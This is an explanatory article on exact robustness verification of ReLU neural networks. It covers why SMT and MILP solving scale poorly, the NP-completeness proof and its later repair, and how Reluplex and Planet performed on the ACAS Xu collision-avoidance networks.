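# Exact robustness verification of neural networks: why SMT solving scales poorly and how later solvers sped it up

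## What exact robustness verification computes and why it is hard

A neural network classifier takes a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, and returns a label. Small changes to those numbers can make the label wrong, even when a person would hardly notice them, and an input altered in this way is called an adversarial example. In *When to Trust AI*, a survey of methods for certifying networks, Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023) reproduce a dashboard-camera image in which a single green pixel changes a network's classification of a traffic light from red to green. They acknowledge that the case is arguably artificial, but add that some modern cars have misread real traffic signs.

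Given a trained network and one input, an exact robustness verifier finds the smallest change to the input that produces a wrong label and proves that no smaller change does. Early verifiers could handle networks of a few hundred units, and their running time rose steeply with network size. The way these networks compute partly explains this growth, as does a theorem about the verification problem itself.

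### Measuring a change

Suppose a change adds v1 to the first coordinate of the input, v2 to the second, and so on. The L-infinity norm of the change is the largest of the absolute values |v1|, |v2|, ..., and the L1 norm is their sum. If pixel values range from 0 for black to 1 for white, brightening three pixels by 0.1 each is a change of size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm and 0.3 in the L1 norm. Brightening all 784 pixels of a 28-by-28 image by 0.1 is still a change of size 0.1 in the L-infinity norm, but 78.4 in the L1 norm. An L-infinity limit therefore allows a slight change to every pixel at once, while an L1 limit allows large changes to only a few pixels.

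The minimum adversarial distortion of an input is its distance, under the chosen norm, to the closest adversarial example. Kwiatkowska and Zhang call the same quantity the maximal safe radius. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, formulate it as minimising the distance from the original input x to x', over all valid inputs x' that the network labels wrongly. For an image, a valid input has no pixel darker than black or brighter than white.

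One can also fix a perturbation radius in advance, usually written ε (epsilon), and check whether any adversarial example lies within it. Doing this for every input in a test set gives the adversarial accuracy, the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly under every allowed perturbation. Verifiers usually run under a time limit, so researchers can often report only the provable adversarial accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the verifier proves robust before time runs out. This share may be lower than the true adversarial accuracy but cannot exceed it.

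### Attacks, incomplete verifiers and exact verifiers

The least computationally demanding way to test a network's robustness is to attack it. An attack is a heuristic search for adversarial examples, which typically follows the slope of the network's output in the direction that favours a wrong label. If it finds one at distance 0.4, the minimum adversarial distortion is at most 0.4. A failed attack gives no lower bound, because a better attack might have succeeded. This has happened in practice. Tjeng and colleagues point to several published defences that looked strong against the attacks of their day but failed against new ones soon afterwards.

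An incomplete verifier replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce over all allowed inputs with a larger set of simpler shape. If the larger set contains no wrong label, the network is robust at that radius, and the radius is a lower bound on the minimum adversarial distortion. If the larger set does contain a wrong label, the verifier cannot determine whether a real input produces that label or whether it appears only because the set was enlarged, so the query remains unresolved. Kwiatkowska and Zhang note that incomplete methods scale better than exact ones.

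An exact verifier, also called a complete verifier, works with the true set of outputs. Given enough time, it answers every query by either finding an adversarial example or proving that none exists. Under a time limit, it resolves only some queries, as an incomplete verifier does, but it resolves more of them when the limit is longer.

Binary search can find the minimum distance to an adversarial example using only yes/no answers from a verifier, as Tjeng and colleagues remark. The search starts with a radius known to be safe and a larger one known to contain an adversarial example, and the verifier checks the midpoint. If it proves robustness there, the midpoint becomes the new safe radius; if it returns an adversarial example, the midpoint becomes the new upper end. Each query halves the gap, so ten queries shrink it about a thousandfold. Alternatively, the solver can minimise the distance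 directly, which takes only one run, though usually a harder one.

### Why a ReLU network is a collection of linear programs

Each unit in a network forms a weighted sum of the values in the layer before it, adds a constant (the bias), and passes the result z through an activation function. The most common activation function, and the one nearly all exact verifiers depend on, is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), max(0, z). A ReLU is active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs zero.

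A linear program (LP) is the problem of minimising or maximising a linear quantity subject to linear constraints. For example, one might minimise 3a + 2b subject to a + b ≥ 4 and a ≥ 1. Computers solve linear programs efficiently, even with many thousands of variables. The weighted sums in a network are linear, and so is an L-infinity limit, which keeps each coordinate of the new input between its old value minus ε and its old value plus ε. For any chosen wrong label, the condition that its score exceeds the correct label's score is also linear.

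The ReLU is the only nonlinear part of the problem, and it is linear on either side of zero. If we assume that a particular ReLU is active, we can replace h = max(0, z) with two linear conditions, z ≥ 0 and h = z. If we assume it is inactive, the conditions are z ≤ 0 and h = 0. Once we have made one of these assumptions for every ReLU in the network, the problem is a linear program. Any solution is an adversarial example with that pattern of active and inactive units. If no pattern has a solution, the network is robust at that radius.

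Each ReLU has two states, so n ReLUs have up to 2^n activation patterns, with one linear program for each. Ten ReLUs give up to 1,024 linear programs, which a laptop can solve quickly, but 300 ReLUs give up to about 2 × 10^90.

One general-purpose tool for this search is a satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver, which decides whether a logical combination of constraints can hold all at once. Each ReLU, with input z and output h, is encoded as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0". One component of the solver chooses a side of each "or", and another checks whether the resulting linear constraints are compatible. If they are not, the solver records the conflict and backtracks. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017), which introduced the SMT solver of that name, notes that with this plain encoding a solver may end up splitting a problem with n ReLUs into all 2^n sub-problems,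 and that this happens in practice as well as in theory.

The other way is a mixed-integer linear program (MILP), a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. This encoding writes z as h − s, where h and s are both at least zero, and adds a variable a that must be 0 or 1. The constraints h ≤ M·a and s ≤ M·(1 − a) let only one of h and s be nonzero. If a = 1, the ReLU is active and h = z; if a = 0, it is inactive and h = 0. M is a constant large enough not to exclude any value the network can reach. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, point out that such constants are guaranteed to exist only if the query bounds every input, which a robustness query does. A MILP solver first lets each a take any value between 0 and 1, which gives a single linear program that also allows solutions the network cannot produce. It then fixes one variable at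 a time to 0 or 1, and drops any branch it can already rule out.

In a case split, a solver runs the query twice, once with a ReLU forced into one state and once with it forced into the other. The speed of both kinds of solver depends heavily on how many case splits they need.

### Two ReLUs by hand

Consider a network with one input x and two ReLUs:

- h1 = max(0, x − 0.2)
- h2 = max(0, −x − 0.1)
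- output y = 2·h1 + h2

The starting input is x = 0, where both ReLUs output zero and y = 0. The label flips when y reaches 0.3. Each ReLU can be active or inactive, so the verifier has four activation patterns to check.

| h1 | h2 | What the pattern requires of x | Output y | Closest x with y ≥ 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| inactive | inactive | −0.1 ≤ x ≤ 0.2 | 0 | none |
| active | inactive | x ≥ 0.2 | 2(x − 0.2) | 0.35 |
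| inactive | active | x ≤ −0.1 | −x − 0.1 | −0.4 |
| active | active | x ≥ 0.2 and x ≤ −0.1 | not applicable | none |

Two of the four linear programs have no solution. With both units inactive, the output is always zero, and with both active, x would have to be above 0.2 and below −0.1. The other two programs give x = 0.35 and x = −0.4. The smaller distance, 0.35, is the minimum adversarial distortion. Proving that no closer adversarial input exists requires all four rows.

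An attack on this network can easily give a misleading result. At x = 0 both ReLUs are inactive, so the attack has no slope to follow. If it starts at x = −0.15, where the output rises as x falls, it moves left to x = −0.4 and stops. This gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the distance to the nearest adversarial example. Binary search could start from that bound. Queries at radius 0.2 and then 0.3 return no adversarial example, a query at 0.35 returns one, and a query at 0.325 returns none. After these four queries, the distance is known to lie between 0.325 and 0.35.

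Some queries require checking fewer than four patterns. At radius 0.15, x lies between −0.15 and 0.15, so the input to the first ReLU, x − 0.2, lies between −0.35 and −0.05. Because this input is always negative, h1 is always inactive and needs no case split. A ReLU that stays in one state for every allowed input is called stable. The input to the second ReLU, −x − 0.1, lies between −0.25 and 0.05, so h2 can be active or inactive, which makes it unstable. This leaves two cases instead of four, and y does not exceed 0.05 in either.

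The limits (−0.35, −0.05) and (−0.25, 0.05) are pre-activation bounds, computed by interval arithmetic. The upper limit of a weighted sum is the bias plus the sum of each weight times the top of its input's range if the weight is positive, or the bottom if it is negative. The lower limit swaps top and bottom. Applying the ReLU to both limits gives the input ranges for the next layer, and the process repeats until the output. This takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

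Increasing the radius to 0.35 changes the bounds to (−0.55, 0.15) for the first ReLU and (−0.45, 0.25) for the second. Both ReLUs are now unstable, so the solver must again consider all four activation patterns. Verifying the same network on the same input can therefore become harder as the radius grows.

Interval arithmetic can also serve as an incomplete verifier, but it can fail to certify a robust network. In the example, at radius 0.3, it allows h1 to reach 0.1 and h2 to reach 0.2, so it puts the output at up to 2 × 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.4, above the threshold. The network is robust at that radius, but the interval bound adds the two maxima as if one input could produce both, when h1 reaches 0.1 only at x = 0.3 and h2 reaches 0.2 only at x = −0.3. The largest radius that interval arithmetic can certify here is just under 0.267. The attack therefore gives an upper bound of 0.4 on the minimum,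 interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of about 0.267, and only the exhaustive case analysis gives the exact value, 0.35.

### The NP-completeness proof

The figure 2^n describes a method that enumerates every case, and a better algorithm might avoid the enumeration. Katz and colleagues argued that the problem is NP-complete, which is the standard reason to doubt that any algorithm can always avoid it. A yes/no problem is in NP if every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check in polynomial time, meaning time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. It is NP-complete if, in addition, every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A polynomial-time algorithm for any NP-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe that none exists.

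The proof starts from 3-SAT, which is NP-complete. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses, each joining three literals with "or", where a literal is a true-or-false variable or its negation. The problem is to decide whether some assignment of the variables makes every clause true. Katz and colleagues showed how to turn any such formula into a ReLU network and a condition on its output, so that some input meets the condition if and only if the formula has a satisfying assignment.

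Write true as 1 and false as 0. A clause with literals q1, q2 and q3 becomes a small piece of network, a gadget, that computes

y = 1 − max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)).

If all three literals are false, the sum is 0, the ReLU outputs 1, and y = 0. If one is true, the sum is 1, the ReLU outputs 0, and y = 1. If two or three are true, the ReLU's input is negative, so it still outputs 0 and y is still 1. Without the ReLU, y would equal the sum and could reach 2 or 3. A negated variable enters the gadget as 1 − x. A final unit adds up the clause outputs, and for a formula with m clauses, the network must satisfy the condition that this total equals m.

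Sälzer and Lange work through the formula (X0 or X1 or X2) and (not X0 or X1 or not X2) and (not X1 or X2 or X3). If X1 and X2 are 1 and the other variables are 0, the literals in the three clauses sum to 2, 2 and 1, so every gadget outputs 1 and the total is the required 3. If X2 is 0 instead, the third clause has no true literal, so its gadget outputs 0 and the total drops to 2.

All this assumes that inputs are 0 or 1, but a network accepts any real number. If every input is one half, the literals of every clause sum to 1.5, so every gadget outputs 1 whether or not the formula has a solution. Katz and colleagues therefore added another gadget for each input, max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), where ε is now a tiny constant, and required its output to lie between 0 and ε. This was meant to force each input close to 0 or 1.

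Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, checked the proof and found that the gadget does not do this. It accepts every input between 0 and 1, including ones it should reject, such as x = 2ε, where both terms are zero. They replace it with max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which is |x − ½| − ½ written with two ReLUs and equals zero only at x = 0 and x = 1.

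Sälzer and Lange also found a gap in the other half of the proof, which places the problem in NP. Katz and colleagues had proposed using the input itself as the certificate and checking it by running the network. But an input is a list of real numbers, and their argument didn't show that those numbers could be written down in reasonable space. Sälzer and Lange instead used the pattern of active and inactive ReLUs, which takes one bit per ReLU and can be checked by solving one linear program. In their 2022 article, they also derive the missing size limit on the inputs from the same argument. The theorem therefore holds despite the gaps in its original proof.

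### How far the hardness reaches

Sälzer and Lange showed that the problem remains NP-complete even for very simple networks, including those with a single hidden layer and a single output, and those whose weights and biases take only three values (zero, one positive number and one negative number). The one-layer construction amounts to an ordinary robustness query. For a formula with k variables and m clauses, the network uses 2k + m ReLUs to compute the sum of |x − ½| over all inputs, minus max(0, 1 − (q1 + q2 + q3)) for each clause, where q1, q2 and q3 are the values of the clause's literals. With inputs between 0 and 1, the sum reaches k/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the subtracted terms are then all zero only if every clause holds. If the starting input has every coordinate equal to ½, the output there is zero, and the inputs between 0 and 1 are exactly those within L-infinity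 distance ½ of it. Asking whether an allowed change can raise the output to k/2 is therefore the same as asking whether the formula has a solution.

Deciding whether an adversarial example exists is NP-complete. Proving that none exists is the complementary problem, which Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, lists as co-NP-complete for ReLU networks. Anyone can check an adversarial example by running the network on it. A proof of robustness, however, has to rule out adversarial examples in every activation pattern, and no known form of proof is always short.

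In the two-ReLU example, which had one input and one hidden layer, only three of the four patterns occurred for any x. More generally, a network with d inputs, ℓ layers (counting the output layer) and at most n units in each hidden layer has at most on the order of n^((ℓ−1)d) linear pieces. For small d this is far below 2^n, so networks with few inputs can be verified by enumerating the pieces. *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification* (Froese, Grillo and colleagues, 2025) proved that essentially nothing better is possible in general, because the number of inputs has to appear in the exponent of the running time. The proof assumes the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a common assumption that 3-SAT requires exponential time. Enumeration is therefore no help for an image with hundreds of pixels.

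Verification remains hard even when each layer is narrow. In *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks*, Bournez, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed that it is NP-complete for networks with one input between 0 and 1 and four ReLUs per layer, if the number of layers may grow. The problem is solvable in polynomial time with one ReLU per layer, and its complexity is open for two and three. The proof encodes a truth assignment in the digits of a single number. In base 4, the digit 1 stands for true and 3 for false, so true, false, true becomes 1/4 + 3/16 + 1/64, or 29/64. Skipping the digits 0 and 2 leaves gaps between the valid codes. The network's output is continuous, so it needs these gaps to change from one reading to the next. The layers first check that the input is close to one of the 2^k valid codes for k variables, then read its digits one at a time.

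*Random Parameter Noise Does Not Make Exact ReLU Verification Easy*, a technical report by Soltanalian (2026), shows that slight random noise in a network's weights does not guarantee that exact verification becomes easy. Such a guarantee would have supported the hope that hard instances depend on delicately balanced weights, which training would never produce. A similar guarantee does exist for the simplex method, the classic algorithm for linear programs. Simplex is slow on certain contrived inputs, but slight random noise makes them easy, which explains why the method works well in practice. For exact verification, Soltanalian adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2^−11, about 0.0005, to every weight and bias of a one-layer network that encodes a 3-SAT formula with m clauses. He uses formulas in which either every clause can hold or at least a tenth of them must fail. The difference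 in output between these two cases grows in proportion to m, fast enough to exceed the accumulated noise, and the noise changes the right answer with probability at most e^(−m/8). An exact verifier that was fast on average over the noise, whatever network it started from, would therefore solve 3-SAT quickly with a randomised algorithm, which hardly anyone thinks possible.

These theorems show that no known algorithm is fast on every instance, and that none exists if the usual conjectures hold. They are weak evidence of how hard trained networks are to verify, because each proof builds its network by hand from a formula, and there is no reason to expect a network trained to recognise digits to encode a hard formula. Soltanalian states that his theorem is not a claim about typical trained networks. Katz and colleagues wrote in 2017 that one must expect poor worst-case performance but that,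 as with other SAT and SMT solvers, performance in practice "can be quite reasonable".

Sälzer and Lange's repaired proof also indicates when exact verification might be reasonably fast. The certificate is the pattern of ReLU states, so the work grows exponentially only with the number of unstable ReLUs, those whose state the pre-activation bounds don't settle. If that number stays below a fixed limit, the problem is solvable in polynomial time, however many inputs and other units the network has. For example, if a network has 10,000 ReLUs and ten are unstable at the radius in question, a verifier has to solve at most 1,024 linear programs for each rival label.

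## Reluplex on aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The earliest SMT verifiers handled only a few hidden units. In *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Verification of Artificial Neural Networks* (2010), Pulina and Tacchella checked a network that predicts one coordinate of a robot arm's tip from the arm's six joint angles. Its three hidden units used the logistic function 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a smooth S-shaped curve, instead of a ReLU. No algorithm can answer every question about such functions exactly, so Pulina and Tacchella covered the curve with boxes and passed the boxes to HySAT, an SMT solver for arithmetic constraints. If the boxes allowed no unsafe output, the network was safe. Otherwise, they ran the real network on the input that had produced the unsafe output, and if the real output was safe, they narrowed the boxes and tried again.

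Proofs took much longer with narrower boxes. To prove that the prediction stays between −0.65 and 0.65 metres, HySAT needed 0.13 seconds with p = 0.5, 30 seconds with p = 0.05, and 96,116 seconds, or nearly 27 hours, with p = 0.005. Katz and colleagues report that the networks in a follow-up, Pulina and Tacchella's *Challenging SMT solvers to verify neural networks* (2012), had at most 20 hidden units.

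Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016), in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*, could work with much larger image networks because they checked a finite set of points instead of a continuous region. A digital image has only 256 levels per pixel and colour, so a region around it contains finitely many images. Their tool, DLV, uses the SMT solver Z3. It starts from the original image and applies a series of small changes, called manipulations, until it leaves the region. Checking every image is still infeasible. If each of 784 pixels may rise one level, fall one level or stay the same, there are 3^784 images, about 10^374. DLV therefore maps the region and the manipulations into the hidden layers and searches layer by layer. The search is guaranteed to find any adversarial example only if every manipulation is minimal, meaning roughly that checking its two endpoints would reveal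 any change of label between them. Katz and colleagues object that such a robustness proof holds only if the finite set represents the continuous region correctly.

### Why an "or" for every ReLU leads to enumeration

The linear part of a general SMT solver, which checks the inequalities, has no constraint connecting a ReLU's input z to its output h until the solver chooses a side of that ReLU's "or". While most ReLUs are undecided, almost every partial choice therefore passes the check, even if it can't lead to a solution. The solver often finds the contradiction only after it has fixed a long chain of ReLUs between the network's input and output.

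Recording such a long conflict helps little, because a conflict involving k ReLUs rules out only one in 2^k activation patterns. For 30 ReLUs, that is about one in a billion, and the next pattern the solver tries may differ from the last by only one ReLU.

Ehlers (2017), in *Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks*, addressed this problem by giving the linear part something to work with before any choice. His tool, Planet, first computes pre-activation bounds (l, u) for every ReLU. For an unstable one it then adds three linear constraints:

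- h ≥ 0
- h ≥ z
- h ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

On a graph of h against z, these constraints enclose a triangle around the bent line of the ReLU. With l = −1 and u = 1, a ReLU with input 0 outputs 0, but the triangle allows any output from 0 to 0.5. The triangle over-approximates the ReLU, but it still lets a linear program reject many partial patterns early.

Planet also uses the triangles to improve the bounds they came from. For each unit, it solves two linear programs to find the smallest and largest possible values, with the property under test as a constraint. Tighter bounds give smaller triangles, which tighten the bounds further, so Planet repeats the process until the changes become small. During the search, a SAT solver (a program for true-or-false formulas) chooses the ReLU states. When a partial pattern makes the linear program infeasible, Planet looks for a small subset of the choices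 that already conflict, because a short conflict rules out far more patterns than a long one.

Katz and colleagues published Reluplex the same year. It instead made the ReLU a basic constraint in the linear part of the solver, so the solver could work on all the ReLUs without first choosing a state for any of them.

### The simplex method underneath

Reluplex extends the simplex method, used here to find values that satisfy a set of linear constraints rather than to minimise an objective. Simplex stores a current value, a lower limit and an upper limit for every variable, as well as a list of equations called the tableau. Each equation expresses one variable, called basic, in terms of others, called non-basic.

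Simplex uses two operations. An update changes the value of a non-basic variable and recomputes the basic variables that depend on it. A pivot swaps a basic variable with a non-basic one by solving the basic variable's equation for the non-basic variable and substituting the result into the other equations. Simplex can't change a basic variable directly, so when one lies outside its limits, it uses a pivot to make that variable non-basic and then updates it.

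A pivot helps only if the other variable can move in the needed direction without leaving its bounds. Suppose s = x + y, where x and y lie between 0 and 1 and s must be at least 3. With x and y both at 1, s is 2, and neither x nor y can increase. Simplex then stops and reports that the constraints have no solution.

### Breaking and repairing ReLUs

Reluplex represents each ReLU by two variables, its input z and its output h. The previous layer's equations determine z, and the next layer's equations use h. Ordinary simplex temporarily lets variables violate their bounds and corrects them one at a time. Reluplex extends this to ReLUs by temporarily letting h differ from max(0, z) and repairing the pair later.

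Reluplex can repair a broken ReLU by setting h to max(0, z) or, if h is at least zero, by setting z to h. It can only change a variable that is non-basic, so it sometimes has to pivot first. A repair may push another variable outside its limits, and correcting that variable may break another ReLU. Reluplex corrects every variable outside its limits before it repairs a broken ReLU.

Katz and colleagues illustrate this with a network that has one input x, two ReLUs and an output y:

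- z1 = x and z2 = −x
- h1 = max(0, z1) and h2 = max(0, z2)
- y = h1 + h2

They ask whether an x between 0 and 1 can give a y between 0.5 and 1. (They describe the output as always equal to the input, but their equations give the input's absolute value, which is the same for these inputs.) To put the linear equations into a tableau, they add three helper variables, a1 = z1 − x, a2 = z2 + x and a3 = y − h1 − h2, each with upper and lower limits of 0. All variables start at 0.

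| Step | x | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | y | What is still wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | y is below 0.5 |
| Set y to 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a3 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a3 with h1, set a3 to 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | h1 differs from max(0, z1) |
| Set z1 to 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a1 is 0.5 |
| Pivot a1 with x, set a1 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | a2 is 0.5 |
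| Pivot a2 with z2, set a2 to 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | nothing |

Reluplex found the answer, x = 0.5, after three pivots and one ReLU repair, without having to choose a state for either ReLU. A solver that splits on every ReLU in advance would have had to check up to four cases.

A repaired pair can break again each time Reluplex corrects something else, so the search could in principle go on forever. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each pair, including the pivots they need, and performs a case split when the count reaches 5, a threshold Katz and colleagues chose by experiment. To split, it sets the lower limit of z to 0 in one branch and the upper limit to 0 in the other. The threshold guarantees that the search ends and limits splits to the ReLUs that need repeated repairs.

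### Tightening bounds and undoing splits

Reluplex can also fix a ReLU as active or inactive by tightening the bounds on its variables. It uses the same rule as interval arithmetic, but applies it to the equations in the tableau instead of layer by layer from input to output. Because pivots rearrange those equations, bounds on the output can also tighten bounds on earlier variables.

After the first pivot in the example, the tableau contains h1 = y − h2 − a3. Since y is at most 1, h2 is at least 0 and a3 is 0, h1 can't exceed 1. This limit comes from the condition on the output.

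If the tighter limits prove a ReLU stable in the current branch, Reluplex doesn't need to split on it there. Reluplex tightens the limits on one variable after every pivot, but it uses all the equations to tighten limits only every few thousand pivots, because the full computation takes time. Katz and colleagues often found that after Reluplex had split on about 10% of the ReLUs, the tighter limits proved the rest stable. For a network with 300 ReLUs, that would mean a search about 30 splits deep, with at most 2^30 (about a billion) combinations instead of 2^300.

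Tightening can also expose a contradiction, when a variable's lower limit ends up above its upper limit. If x in the example were limited to values between 0 and 0.4, h1 would be at most 0.4 and h2 would be 0, so y would be at most 0.4. The query requires y to be at least 0.5, so Reluplex could immediately report that there is no solution.

When Reluplex finds a contradiction deep in the search, it identifies the split that caused it. Katz and colleagues describe a search with eight nested splits in which a conflict follows from the fifth but is found only after the eighth. Reluplex can then undo the eighth, seventh and sixth splits together. A simpler search would first try the other branch of each, and all of those branches would fail for the same reason.

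### The comparison with general solvers

Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex on networks for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft that the US Federal Aviation Administration was developing. An early design stored its decisions in a lookup table of more than two gigabytes, which raised doubts about whether certified aircraft hardware had enough memory. A prototype replaced the table with 45 neural networks that together needed less than three megabytes.

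Each of the 45 networks handles one of five previous advisories combined with one of nine values of the time until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network has five inputs: the distance to the intruder, the angle to the intruder, the intruder's heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. Its six hidden layers contain 300 ReLUs in total. The five outputs are scores for the possible advisories (clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right), and the system selects the advisory with the lowest score. Engineers had tested an earlier system of this family in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but simulation can't show that a network behaves correctly on inputs that weren't simulated.

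Katz and colleagues first compared Reluplex with four general SMT solvers (CVC4, Z3, Yices and MathSat) and with Gurobi, a commercial solver for linear and mixed-integer programs. They chose two of the 45 networks arbitrarily and wrote eight simple queries. Each query tested whether some input could make a particular output at least as large as a given constant. Each solver had a four-hour limit per query. The table gives the solution times in seconds, with a dash for each failure.

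| Solver | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVC4 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Z3 | – | – | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Yices | 1 | 37 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| MathSat | 2,040 | 9,780 | – | – | – | – | – | – |
| Gurobi | 1 | 1 | 1 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Reluplex | 8 | 2 | 7 | 7 | 93 | 4 | 7 | 9 |

Reluplex solved all eight queries in a total of 137 seconds. Gurobi solved only three, but it was faster on those. According to its logs, Gurobi finished quickly whenever it could avoid case splits and timed out whenever it needed them. Katz and colleagues had encoded the problem for Gurobi using one very large constant M for every ReLU. Later mixed-integer verifiers did much better with Gurobi by computing tight bounds first.

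All eight queries had a solution, so a solver only had to find one suitable input. This suits Reluplex, which repairs a candidate solution step by step, but the results give little evidence of how quickly it can prove that no solution exists. The larger experiment on ACAS Xu provides that evidence.

### Ten properties of the ACAS Xu networks

Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that the advisories should satisfy and used Reluplex to search for a violation of each. In the table below, "proved" means that no violation exists, and depth is the largest number of nested splits for each network, averaged over the networks in the row. Times and splits are totals for those networks.

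| Property | Outcome | Seconds | Splits | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Distant, much slower intruder: the score for clear of conflict stays below a threshold | proved on 41 networks, timed out on 4 | 394,517 | 1,522,384 | 47 |
| 2. Same situation: clear of conflict never scores worst | proved on 1 network | 463 | 88,388 | 55 |
| | violated on 35 networks | 82,419 | 284,515 | 44 |
| 3. Intruder straight ahead and approaching: never clear of conflict | proved on 42 networks | 28,156 | 52,080 | 22 |
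| 4. Intruder straight ahead, moving away but slower: never clear of conflict | proved on 42 networks | 12,475 | 23,940 | 21 |
| 5. Near intruder approaching from the left: strong right | proved on 1 network | 19,355 | 58,914 | 46 |
| 6. Intruder sufficiently far away: clear of conflict | proved on 1 network | 180,288 | 548,496 | 50 |
| 7. Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | timed out on 1 network | – | – | – |
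| 8. Large vertical separation after weak left: clear of conflict or weak left | violated on 1 network | 40,102 | 116,697 | 69 |
| 9. Nearby intruder after weak right: strong left | proved on 1 network | 99,634 | 227,002 | 48 |
| 10. Far-away intruder: clear of conflict | proved on 1 network | 19,944 | 88,520 | 49 |

Property 1 took about 110 hours on the 41 networks where Reluplex finished, an average of 2.7 hours each. Property 6 took 50 hours on a single network. The completed runs took roughly ten days in total.

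Property 2 failed on 35 networks, but Katz and colleagues later judged this acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory. An aircraft that has just received a different advisory may therefore not get "clear of conflict" even when the intruder is far away. For property 8, Reluplex found an input on which the network's output differed from that of the lookup table it was meant to replace. Simulations had already revealed this discrepancy, and the developers planned to correct it by retraining the network.

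Katz and colleagues described these networks as an order of magnitude larger than any that existing methods could verify, which is consistent with Pulina and Tacchella's 20 hidden units.

### How the cost grows with the radius

Katz and colleagues also ran robustness queries on one ACAS Xu network, at five arbitrary input points and five L-infinity radii. The solution times in seconds for three of the points were as follows:

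| Radius | Point 1 | Point 3 | Point 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 57, robust | 1, robust | 6, robust |
| 0.025 | 609, robust | 53, robust | 221, robust |
| 0.05 | 24, adversarial example | 99, robust | 1,331, robust |
| 0.075 | 239, adversarial example | 436, robust | 4,344, robust |
| 0.1 | 135, adversarial example | 863, robust | 14,560, robust |

At point 5, increasing the radius tenfold made the proof about 2,400 times slower, and just doubling it from 0.05 to 0.1 made the proof eleven times slower. As in the two-ReLU example, more ReLUs become unstable as the region grows.

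Point 1 behaves differently because it has an adversarial example somewhere between 0.025 and 0.05. Once the radius is large enough to include one, Reluplex can stop as soon as it finds it. The slowest query for this point was the proof at 0.025, the largest safe radius of the five. This matters when computing the minimum adversarial distortion by binary search, because the search repeatedly tests radii just below the answer, where Reluplex has to prove that the largest safe regions contain no adversarial example.

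Katz and colleagues also describe a stronger property, global robustness, which requires small input changes to have small effects everywhere, not only near one chosen point. To check it, they place two copies of the network side by side and let the copies' inputs differ slightly. This doubles the number of ReLUs and removes the restriction to a small region. Reluplex could prove global robustness only for small networks.

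### Where the time went

Katz and colleagues argue that the search stayed far from the worst case. The largest depth they report is 69, out of 300 ReLUs, which means many ReLUs never needed a split. (Depths for properties tested on several networks are averages, so an individual run may have gone deeper.) The number of splits is stronger evidence than the depth, since 69 nested splits could still produce 2^69 cases, or about 6 × 10^20. Reluplex performed 116,697 splits on the query with depth 69, so it discarded nearly all the possible branches early.

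Even so, the number of splits explains most of the variation in running time. Dividing running time by splits in each row of the ACAS Xu table gives 0.2 to 0.55 seconds per split, except for the one network on which Reluplex proved property 2, where it gives about 5 milliseconds. Property 4 needed an average of 570 splits per network, and property 1 needed an average of about 37,000.

Each split takes a fraction of a second, which is slow for a computer, because of the simplex work between splits. A network with 300 ReLUs and five outputs gives a tableau of at least 305 equations in more than 900 variables, counting the helper variables. A pivot may have to substitute one equation into many of the others. Katz and colleagues say that a large network can require millions of pivots, and bound tightening adds computation to each one. A faster simplex engine would make every split faster without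 reducing the number of splits.

General SMT solvers were also slowed by exact arithmetic. They store numbers as fractions, whose numerators and denominators can become very long over many pivots. Katz and colleagues estimate that this is usually at least ten times slower than floating-point arithmetic. Reluplex uses floating-point arithmetic instead, which introduces some rounding error. Slow arithmetic can't fully explain the SMT solvers' poor results, because Gurobi also uses floating point and still failed on five of the eight queries.

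Weak bounds were at least as important. Until a ReLU is split, the basic version of Reluplex has no equation linking its input z to its output h, only separate limits on each. If z lies between −1 and 1 and h between 0 and 1, Reluplex allows any output up to 1 for an input of 0, while Planet's triangular approximation allows at most 0.5. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification*, a 2019 comparison of such methods, confirms that Planet's approximation is tighter. With looser constraints, a solver has to make more splits before it finds a contradiction.

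Large input regions make the bounds weaker still. Property 7, on which Reluplex timed out, covers every angle and almost the full range of distances and speeds. Properties 3 and 4 cover intruders almost exactly ahead at distances between 1,500 and 1,800 feet, and Reluplex took about 11 minutes per network on property 3 and 5 minutes on property 4. Region size doesn't fully explain the running time, though. Property 9 also covers a fairly narrow region, but Reluplex took nearly 28 hours to check it on one network.

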